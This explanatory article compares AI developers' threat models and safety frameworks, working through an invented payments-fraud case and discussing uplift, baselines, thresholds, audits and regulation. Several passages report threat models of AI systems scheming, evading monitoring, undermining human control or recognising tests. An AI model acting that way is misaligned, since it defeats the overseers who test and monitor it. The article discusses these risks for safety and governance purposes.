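# Should AI developers share threat models? Comparable results against shared blind spots

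## What is an AI threat model, and which parts of it could be made common?

An AI threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps, and how much the system would contribute. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write threat models to decide which dangers to test for before they release a system. The practice comes from computer security and national security, where analysts try to anticipate what an attacker would do. AI developers apply it to a short list of severe harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

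Most of these companies also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a test shows a dangerous ability. The companies' threat models differ in wording and detail, so two companies may both report on "cyber risk" but mean rather different things by it. One remedy would be for all developers to use the same threat model. How well this would work depends on which parts they share, because a company can adopt some parts of a threat model from outside and develop the rest itself.

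### What a threat model contains

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which the largest American developers belong, describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how an AI system could contribute to it, or they can start from something the system does well and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum recommends doing both. The two approaches produce threat models with much the same parts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, quotes one developer's list of these parts: actors, attack pathways, "model capability bottlenecks" and types of harm.

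Take an invented case, far too small for any safety framework but easy to follow. Criminals use an AI system to trick a company's payments staff into sending money to the wrong account. A threat model for it would contain:

- Actor: a gang of five with an informal leader, some money to spend, and a plan that runs for days rather than months.
- Target: the clerks who can change a supplier's bank details and release a payment.
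- Steps: find out who handles payments, write to that person in a supplier's name, answer the questions that come back, get the payment released, move the money before anyone notices.
- The AI system's contribution: fluent messages, quick and plausible answers, and the capacity to run many such exchanges at once.
- Harm: the money lost.

The gang is based on a profile of a small, financially motivated criminal group in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University. The group in the profile has between $50,000 and $1 million and is reasonably good with AI tools. It knows little about the company it is targeting, and an AI system would help it most by filling that gap.

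The steps in the list make up one harm pathway, a chain from an AI capability or behaviour to a harm. A full threat model would include several. The gang could telephone instead of writing, or pose as the finance director. Harm could also occur without a criminal, for example if an AI agent handling the company's invoices paid the wrong account by mistake. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its own approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) divide severe harms into misuse by a user, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes, and structural harms for which no single party is at fault. They exclude structural harms from their scope, along with mistakes, which they expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with. Every threat model requires such choices, and they determine what the developer will later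 test.

### From threat model to test and threshold

For misuse, Shah and colleagues set out how a threat model leads to a decision. Analysts describe the most plausible pathways to harm, identify the abilities an AI system would need for them, write tasks that test those abilities, and decide beforehand which score should trigger a response.

In the payments case, the gang knows roughly how such frauds work but struggles to learn about the company and to keep a sceptical clerk convinced. The developer therefore tests those two steps and ignores, for example, the system's general grasp of accounting. A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that a harm pathway requires. Here, the AI system might correspond with a program that plays the clerk, and the developer might repeat the test a few hundred times. Zhang suggests spreading tests for this sort of group over several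 sessions, since the group would keep trying for days.

In a more expensive test, volunteers would attempt the task, half with the AI system and half with a search engine and ordinary software. The difference between the groups measures uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a task compared with other available tools. Researchers have run such trials on far more serious subjects. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Uplift always depends on the comparison. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to "a relevant baseline", and whoever designs the study decides what counts as relevant.

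The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop. The threshold might be that the system lets a gang with no inside knowledge deceive payments staff twice as often as the gang could without it. To test for this, the developer needs a score to use as a proxy, such as success in 60 per cent of the simulated exchanges. If the system scores below that, the developer argues that it lacks the ability to do the harm and needs no special safeguards. If it scores above, the developer adds safeguards and must then judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the system or train it further, which the Frontier Model Forum treats as a separate threshold.

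An error early in this chain affects every later step. If real gangs stopped writing to clerks last year, the test behind the 60 per cent line measures the wrong thing, however carefully the developer runs it.

### Threat modelling and risk modelling

A threat model can be written entirely in words, while a risk model adds estimates of likelihood and severity to a threat model or other scenario. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, combined with risk estimation. It treats threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that deals with adversaries who intend harm, but notes that others, including the US standards agency NIST, use the term for accidents too. AI developers also tend to use the wider meaning. The Frontier Model Forum,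 for example, counts "advanced autonomous behavior" among its threats.

Their more useful point is that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. Even if an AI system deceives the simulated clerk 60 per cent of the time, nobody yet knows how many gangs will try this, whether real companies phone the supplier before changing its bank details, or how much money they lose each time.

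Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to fill such gaps for nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate these first for a world with little or no AI use, then again for attackers using AI systems that reach a given score on standard tests. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter formula, in which expected harm is attempts × probability of success × loss per success. The AI system's contribution is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it.

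Some made-up figures for the payments case: without AI, gangs make 200 attempts a year, 1 in 100 succeeds, and a success costs $50,000. The 1 in 100 is itself a product. The gang reaches the right clerk half the time, convinces one clerk in ten, and one payment in five gets past the company's second check (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01). With AI, the gangs make 600 attempts and convince one clerk in five, which doubles the success rate to 0.02. The system's contribution is then

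(600 × 0.02 × $50,000) − (200 × 0.01 × $50,000) = $600,000 − $100,000 = $500,000 a year.

### Five layers that developers could share

Developers could hold any of five layers in common. With the payments case they would work out like this:

| Layer | What it fixes | What it leaves to each developer |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What "small criminal group" and "uplift" mean | Which actors and pathways to worry about |
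| Documentation template | That everyone reports the actor, the baseline, the test set-up and the result | What to write under each heading |
| Reference scenarios | That everyone analyses the gang that writes to a clerk in a supplier's name | Further scenarios, estimates and tests |
| Numerical assumptions | 200 attempts a year without AI, 1 in 100 successful, $50,000 each | How far its own system changes those figures |
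| Tests with thresholds | The simulated clerk and the 60 per cent line | Extra tests, stricter lines, choice of safeguards |

Zhang's proposal belongs to the vocabulary layer. It describes any actor by six attributes (technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time), each with four or five defined levels. The phrase "moderately capable actor" would cover both the payments gang and Zhang's other example, a radicalised graduate researcher working alone in a university laboratory, but a sensible test for one would be useless for the other. Developers could adopt the vocabulary without agreeing on a threat model, and Zhang argues that it would make their disagreements visible. Without it, two companies that report uplift may be measuring it from different baselines.

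*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard template for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, since none was in wide use. Zhang would go further and have developers fill in the actor's profile before they run the test, much as medical researchers register a trial in advance, with an outside body to audit the entries and keep a public register. A form would show that a developer had left the baseline blank, but not that it had overlooked a pathway the form doesn't list, such as one through the company's own invoice-paying agent.

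Sharing reference scenarios starts to determine what developers look for. Touzet and colleagues describe the nuclear industry's version, the design basis accident. Regulators require a plant to show that it would stay within fixed limits under specified accidents, such as a break in a coolant pipe. Each plant passes or fails, which makes plants easy to compare. But the method had trouble with accidents like Three Mile Island in 1979, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors, and the industry now adds a probabilistic analysis that can cover thousands of accident sequences. Touzet and colleagues doubt that a fixed list could give the same kind of guarantee for AI as for a reactor, since nobody can write down a complete set of credible accidents for a general-purpose system. A reference list could still serve as a minimum set of scenarios for developers to consider.

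Without common numbers, two developers can reach opposite decisions from the same test results. Suppose a second developer counts the AI tools already on the market as part of the ordinary world. On its baseline, gangs make 400 attempts and 1.5 in 100 succeed, so they already steal $300,000 a year and the new system adds only $300,000. If both companies have promised to act at $400,000, the first adds safeguards and the second releases the system, though neither has made a mistake. Real developers also have to choose a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a baseline frozen at some past date with one that moves as other systems appear, and warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which many small increases add up while no single one crosses a threshold.

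Developers could agree on the numbers and still be wrong. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to an estimate of $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. They describe their parameter values as illustrative. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' report, experts give a best guess and a confidence interval for every parameter at every level of capability. When nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, they differed much more over quantities such as the number of attempts than over probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and publish them so that experts can find where they disagree, which a single official figure would hide.

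For tests with thresholds, Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared measurement procedure, with each company free to set a stricter threshold. In the policies they compared, OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much extra harm to expect, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A common test would end that confusion, but it would also give developers a common scenario. Even if they shared only a test with a simulated clerk, they would all be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the danger comes through clerks.

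### The dispute

People who want common threat models argue that they would make developers' results comparable. If every developer assumes the same attackers, measures against the same baseline and runs the same test, two scores differ only because the developers' systems or safeguards differ. The few experts who understand both AI and a field such as pathogens could stop repeating the same analysis for each company, and auditors and regulators could review more companies with the same staff.

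Critics fear that a common threat model would lead every developer to miss the same threats. If teams work separately, one of them might think of the invoice-paying agent. A team that has filled in every heading of a standard also has a respectable document, and so may have less reason to keep looking. Within a single company, Shah and colleagues similarly want the people who attack the safeguards kept apart from the people who build them, to reduce the risk of "shared blind spots".

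A blind spot is a harm pathway that a threat model leaves out. Common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail. For example, the developer's test, the auditor's check and the regulator's threshold would all miss the invoice agent if all three were based on the clerk scenario. In a monoculture, many organisations rely on the same model or method, so they can all end up with the same blind spot. The added risk from a monoculture depends on the probability that separate teams would have missed the same thing anyway.

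There is little direct evidence on AI, where the first safety frameworks date from late 2023. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one of the few cases in which outsiders redid a developer's analysis. In its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, DeepMind claimed that a model was unable to scheme, that is, to work covertly against its developer. Its threat model was based on the theory that severe harm requires an AI system with both stealth and situational awareness (a grasp of its own circumstances). The reviewers drew up their own pathways to harm and concluded that "mundane unreliability" could also cause severe harm. One review of one developer can't show how often a second analysis would find something new. Much of the argument over shared threat models therefore relies on evidence from software engineering,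 hazard analysis, banking and insurance, which have used both common and separate methods for longer.

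## How alike are AI developers' threat models today?

AI developers already plan for much the same dangers. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that eleven of them track biological or chemical weapons, ten track cyberattacks, and six track AI systems that automate AI research, which are the three most common threat models. Fewer track systems that copy themselves to other computers, persuade people on a large scale or only pretend to share their developer's aims. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, is the outlier. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and it left out nuclear risks and self-replication because it considered the research on them immature.

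Besides listing dangers, a threat model covers who the attacker is, what that attacker could do without AI, and how much harm counts as severe. Developers differ much more on these points than on which dangers they list.

### Four frameworks after the revisions of 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have replaced the versions of their frameworks that METR compared. Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April. OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In May 2026 it added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, but in the announcement OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach.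 In August it applied the Preparedness Framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, and concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

| Developer | Domains tracked | Actors assumed | Type of threshold | How much is public | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyber operations, automated AI research | People with basic technical training; state programmes with moderate resources | What the model can do, with required safeguards for each level | Threat models in regular Risk Reports | Outside reviewers, subject to approval by a trust |
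| OpenAI | Older document: biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement. Newer document: CBRN, cyber, manipulation, loss of control | Novices with basic training, experts, small organisations | What the model can do | Definition of each level, with examples in the newer document | Internal Safety Advisory Group; outside experts if OpenAI chooses |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | For CBRN, actors with low to medium resources | Mostly extra expected harm; for AI research, what the model can do | Threshold definitions, without the scenarios behind them | Internal governance bodies; outside experts as needed |
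| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological, loss of control | State and non-state actors, divided by skill | Whether the model "substantially contributes" to a listed scenario | Scenarios and example abilities, without the detailed steps | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk; outside experts in some workshops |

Anthropic's domains, actors and thresholds in the table come from version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in May 2025, which is the version METR compared. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research institute GovAI, explains that, like the company's reports on single models, these reports describe threat models, test results and safeguards, but they also assess the overall risk.

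Anthropic has also gone furthest in letting outsiders check its work. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy promised only to "work towards a practice of" public external review, as the blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request external review of a Risk Report since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. The other three companies make these decisions internally. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that company's revision, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment. Even at Anthropic, reviewers given a finished report may notice a missing pathway only if they draw up their own list of pathways, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's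 safety case did.

### The same dangers, modelled differently

Developers agree most closely about biological weapons. Nearly all of them picture someone with some scientific training and no weapons experience. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy mentions people with an undergraduate science degree, the Abu Dhabi company G42 describes someone with introductory biology, and Meta describes "small cells" of low or moderate skill. But developers label this person differently. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a "novice", while Microsoft gives a science education as its example of a "medium-skilled actor", so the same science graduate could fit both labels.

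Some companies put most of their CBRN work into biology. OpenAI says it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats because much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is classified and the material is hard to obtain. Meta leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons.

Developers also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. Meta counts an outcome only if nobody could achieve it today with existing tools other than general-purpose AI. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic judged its safeguards by how much help a determined user could get "relative to other available tools", a baseline that rises whenever a rival releases something better. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, OpenAI's baseline is frozen and Anthropic's was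 moving.

A company with a frozen baseline may still let rivals' products influence whether it releases a model. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind considers whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's version 2.2 contain similar clauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that such clauses could let the whole industry lower its standards.

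Definitions of severe harm differ even more, including within one company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Its Frontier Governance Framework uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind refers to harm "at severe scale" and gives no figure for its thresholds.

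In the cyber domain, OpenAI's tiers and Google DeepMind's threshold cover attacks on computer systems. Meta's framework covers those too, but its third cyber scenario is fraud using automated impersonation, messaging and money laundering. The payments gang would fall under Meta's framework if it ran its trick on a large enough scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably leave it to ordinary abuse monitoring.

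Loss of control has the least settled threat models. Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out their undermining human control, and separate thresholds for AI systems that speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI has three tiers of increasing autonomy and skill at deception, most of which it calls exploratory. Meta starts with how a developer could lose the ability to evaluate a system before release or monitor it afterwards. It doesn't list the catastrophes that might follow because it expects many to be unforeseeable. All three companies' threat models include a model that evades monitoring. Meta also includes a pathway that requires no deception, in which AI development speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than the company can test for them.

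### Should developers test for manipulation?

The developers disagree most plainly about persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, had a category for it. The April 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

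Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one would expect severe additional harm. Google DeepMind (2026) studies this in experiments that record participants' attitudes to a question, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI, a conversation with an AI system explicitly instructed to steer them, or a conversation with one given no such instruction. Afterwards, the researchers measure how far attitudes and behaviour have shifted and how often the model attempts manipulation.

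OpenAI returned to harmful manipulation in May 2026 because its new document had to cover it. OpenAI lists it beside cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, but sets no tiers for it and argues that companies can best deal with risks such as influence operations by monitoring systems after release. Meta's framework has no manipulation domain.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from similar premises. Both call the research immature, and Google DeepMind also expects the harm to build up slowly, which is one of its reasons for not recommending very costly security. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for an influence operation, which uses many accounts and leaves traces that a monitoring team can follow. It is weaker for a chatbot that gradually changes one user's beliefs in private conversation, because there may be no campaign to detect. It fails if a company publishes a model's weights and can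 no longer see how people use it. Google DeepMind's experiments can detect private persuasion before release, though a shift in attitude during a study falls far short of large-scale harm.

### What scoring twelve frameworks showed

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the same twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It derived 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100 per cent on each. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers scored the companies and two others checked the scores. All four considered only the commitments in each company's framework, and ignored its reports on individual models.

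Overall scores range from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best provision any competitor had written for each criterion would score 54 per cent.

The companies' threat models are alike mainly in what they leave out. None of the companies committed to a process for finding new domains of risk, and none scored above 10 per cent on feeding the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) back into its risk models. None published likelihood and severity scores for those models. Meta scored highest for risk modelling, with 41 per cent, followed by xAI with 31. xAI had published a five-step biological and chemical weapons pathway, which SaferAI considered the industry's best practice.

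Outside validation of threat models was almost absent. SaferAI credits only Anthropic with mentioning it, in a sentence about model theft that expects security audits to include "independent validation of threat modeling". For its main risk domains, such as biological weapons, Anthropic promised to make "a compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and most consequential threat models, but did not promise an outside check.

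These scores are weak evidence of what happens inside the companies. SaferAI acknowledges that a company with careful private analysis and a short public document would score badly, and that it gives credit for a commitment whether or not the process behind it is any good. Rankings also depend on what the assessor counts. SaferAI gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The gaps in the published documents are easier to trust than the ranking, because anyone can check them against the text. Meta's current framework does describe periodic workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and Meta concedes there that it can't anticipate every scenario.

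### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. Its safety and security chapter names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each, signatories must develop scenarios, model the risk and define risk tiers. According to the Code's text, as quoted by METR, the tiers must be measurable, be defined in terms of model capabilities and include at least one that the company's model has not reached.

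The Code requires signatories to use risk modelling methods that are at least "state of the art", but it doesn't specify which attackers, baseline, pathways or probabilities to use. Two companies could therefore comply fully while modelling different attackers with different methods. OpenAI's public document has no tiers for manipulation, but it only summarises the fuller framework that signatories must give the EU's AI Office. Meta refused to sign the Code when it appeared in July 2025, which may help explain why its framework has no manipulation domain.

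California's Senate Bill 53 is looser about method. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. The fines may discourage companies from publishing detailed threat models, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one.

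### How far the five layers have converged

Developers now use many of the same names for risk domains, partly because of the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has successive sections on systemic risk identification, analysis and acceptance determination, which are also the titles of three successive commitments in the Code. The framework's definition of loss of control includes autonomous conduct that would be "a crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a person did it, wording that closely follows the California statute. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework has no category called loss of control.

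Imitation explains more of the similarity. Google DeepMind cites METR's comparison, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, and the Forum's technical reports as background to its own framework. OpenAI credits METR's original proposal. Meta's four tests for including a risk (plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable") nearly match OpenAI's five, and Meta's definition of "plausible" covers most of what OpenAI means by "measurable". Both companies would therefore tend to exclude the same slow, reversible harms. Google DeepMind wrote in April 2026 that it uses evaluations to "test the specific threats and risk scenarios identified through our threat modeling", and the same words appear in OpenAI's document six weeks later. One company may have copied the other, or both may have drawn on a common draft or adviser.

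The companies' documentation has partly converged, mostly because rules require it. All four now publish regular reports on threats, tests and safeguards, though the names and levels of detail differ. The Code and the California law both require such reports, but neither sets a common format for reporting experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* tries to provide one for biology and chemistry.

Reference scenarios are harder to compare because only Meta publishes a list of them. The attackers in the biological thresholds are similar enough to suggest a common core, and the companies also take advice from similar places. OpenAI consults the Frontier Model Forum and government agencies, Google DeepMind reviews its framework in light of "information shared through industry forums", and Meta runs workshops with outside specialists. The companies show little sign of sharing numerical assumptions, apart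 from the $1 billion figure that OpenAI takes from California law and xAI also uses.

Developers have converged least on tests with thresholds. Meta uses some widely available third-party tests but has no fixed set that it applies to every model. METR found that only xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. SaferAI gave eight of the twelve companies 10 per cent or less for quantitative risk thresholds. Common suppliers could still make the tests more alike than they appear from the policies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all say they use outside domain experts but don't name them, so readers can't tell whether the same few specialists advise all three.

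## What is gained when developers use the same threat model?

A common threat model could make developers' results comparable, spare scarce experts repeated work and make oversight easier. It could also receive closer scrutiny, because critics would have one model to examine instead of many. These gains overlap. For example, an auditor can rank two companies only if their results are comparable.

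### Comparable results

Suppose two developers publish results on the payments fraud. Developer A recruits 60 people with no experience of fraud and asks them to find out who handles payments at a company. Half use A's system and half use a search engine. About half of each group finds the right clerk, so A reports "no uplift". Developer B hires professionals who test companies' defences by imitating fraudsters. They attempt the whole chain, from finding the clerk to getting the payment released, and succeed in 4 per cent of attempts without B's system and 6 per cent with it. B reports that its system makes fraudsters 1.5 times as successful.

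A's system looks safer, yet A and B could have tested the same system. Suppose it doesn't help anyone find the clerk but does make their messages more convincing:

| Attacker | Finds the clerk | Convinces the clerk | Gets past the second check | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the system | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Novice with the system | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Professional without the system | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
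| Professional with the system | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

A tested only the search for the clerk, the one step that the system doesn't change. If A had tested the whole chain, it would have reported that the system doubled novices' success, and B would have reported no uplift if it had tested only that search.

Even multipliers for the same steps are hard to rank. The system doubles the novices' success rate but gives them only one extra payment per 100 attempts, while it raises the professionals' rate by a factor of 1.5 and gives them two. Which group does more damage depends on how many attempts each one makes, and neither report includes those numbers.

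A shared scenario would fix most of this. Both developers would use the same gang, test every step, allow the comparison group the same tools and publish both success rates instead of a ratio. If their results still differed, the systems would be much more likely to be the cause. Developers are some way from such an agreement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who also noted the lack of a standard reporting template.

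Developers using a common scenario could still differ in how much effort they put into testing. A might give its volunteers an afternoon, while B gives them two weeks, coaches them in writing prompts and switches off the safeguards that make the system refuse. The same system could then show an uplift of 1.2 times in A's test and 2 times in B's. The scenario could specify the hours and the safeguards, but it could hardly specify how skilfully and persistently testers try to get the most out of a system, and a developer that hopes to stay below a threshold has a reason not to try very hard. Chance also affects the results of small trials. With 30 volunteers in each group, a system that really doubled success from 10 to 20 per cent would show no gain in nearly one trial in five. The workshop's participants also worried about gaming and about models that can recognise a test.

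Developers would also have to combine their numbers in the same way. The figure of 0.01 for novices comes from multiplying three chances as if they were independent. Suppose half of all companies are careless and half are careful. At the careless ones, the gang convinces 18 per cent of clerks and gets 36 per cent of payments past the second check; at the careful ones, the figures are 2 and 4 per cent. The averages are still 10 and 20 per cent, but the whole chain succeeds 1.64 times in 100 instead of once. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models assume independence, rarely with good reason. A model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at evading detection. Checking for such links quickly becomes laborious, since five parameters make 10 pairs and ten make 45.

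If every developer used the simple multiplication, their results would be comparable but all about 40 per cent too low. Developers might still rank their systems correctly but make the wrong decisions about them. For example, a company that had promised to act if added losses reached $600,000 a year would release the payments system, which appeared to add $500,000 but would really add $820,000.

Omitting a pathway can also reverse the ranking. Suppose one system is better at writing and another at speaking. In the shared scenario, where the gang writes to the clerk, the first adds $500,000 a year and the second $300,000. By telephone, which the scenario leaves out, the first adds $100,000 and the second $900,000. Every developer would treat the less harmful system as the more dangerous one, and the precise figures would make the mistake harder to see. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra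 detail built on thin data can give "a false sense of accuracy". They also observe that most evaluations use controlled, simplified conditions to make results reproducible and comparable, which is partly why the results are a poor guide to real-world risk. Bank regulators face the same trade-off when they ask for comparable capital figures.

Because any set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, the workshop's participants thought that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards or find the step where an attacker most needs help. But it is poor evidence that a system is safe to release, which is what thresholds are meant to decide.

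### Less repeated work for scarce experts

Jackson and colleagues consider human specialists the most valid source of risk estimates, but say they are scarce, and those who also understand AI are scarcer still. Estimation uses up their time quickly, because limiting bias requires structured sessions and an experienced facilitator. The workshop considered two substitutes. Skilled general forecasters sometimes match specialists, but nobody yet knows whether they can judge how much an AI capability helps with one step of a cyberattack. Language models prompted to act as experts are cheap, but they are the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

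If developers shared a threat model, specialists would need to estimate the baseline without AI only once, because it is the same for every developer. Each developer would still need its own estimate of how far its system changes that baseline. Suppose each estimate takes six experts one day. Five developers working separately would use 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 expert-days. If they shared the baseline, they would use 6 + (5 × 6) = 36.

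Jackson and colleagues suggest that developers could also reuse parts of the models, such as lists of attackers' steps and risk factors that recur in many scenarios. They say a good starting point is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers have used against real computer systems. Murray and colleagues used it to break down the attacks in their cyber models, so another team could reuse those steps and spend its time on the probabilities. Experts are hardest to find for CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and no equivalent catalogue exists for these domains. The likely reason is that cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to catalogue them, while loss of control has no historical record.

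Even in cyber, the catalogue describes human attackers, whose habits change fairly slowly. A team that relied on it alone would have no entry for an AI system that attacks on its own initiative. Somebody also has to keep shared components up to date, and the workshop's participants thought risk modelling and AI evaluation already had too few resources to keep up.

Developers do share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part so far. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

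- vulnerabilities, such as a way to get round a model's safeguards;
- threats, which here means attempts to gain access to AI models or manipulate them, not harms that people cause with them;
- capabilities of concern, such as skills relevant to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or autonomous action.

Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, which include designing evaluations and profiling attackers. One company can therefore warn the others about a dangerous ability, and they can write a test for it. But threat models are not a separate category, and this list doesn't require a company to share its pathways or estimates. The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but its brief doesn't describe any.

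Wider sharing would meet obstacles that the Forum has already encountered. It built legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, and it warns that companies will stop sharing if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing an advantage. Workshop participants saw more promise in sharing the structure of a risk model than its raw numbers, because the numbers are more sensitive and transfer less well between settings. If they are right, developers would share less of the baseline than one would expect from the 24 saved expert-days.

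Those 24 days also provide a check on the estimates. If five panels estimate how many frauds gangs attempt, and four say about 200 while one says 2,000, the developers know they have a problem. With a single panel, they would have no such warning. Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind. But the repetition is worthwhile only if the panels are separate. If the same six people advise all five developers, the extra sessions only repeat their opinions, and sharing the baseline loses almost nothing.

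### One measure for auditors

To judge two developers by the same measure, an auditor needs access to the evidence, independence from the companies, a common scenario and baseline, and a threshold that neither developer set. The state laws of 2026 do much more to provide access and independence than to establish a common scenario, baseline and threshold.

The Illinois General Assembly has gone furthest with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which covers developers that train the largest models and have revenues above $500 million a year. From January 2028 they must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor may see unredacted documents, though perhaps only on the company's premises and without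 taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

However, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, and assesses its internal controls. The developer sets its own thresholds. Suppose A promises in its framework to test whether novices can find the clerk, and B promises to test professionals on the whole chain. If both do so, both should pass. The public will learn that both companies kept their word, but not whose system helps fraudsters more.

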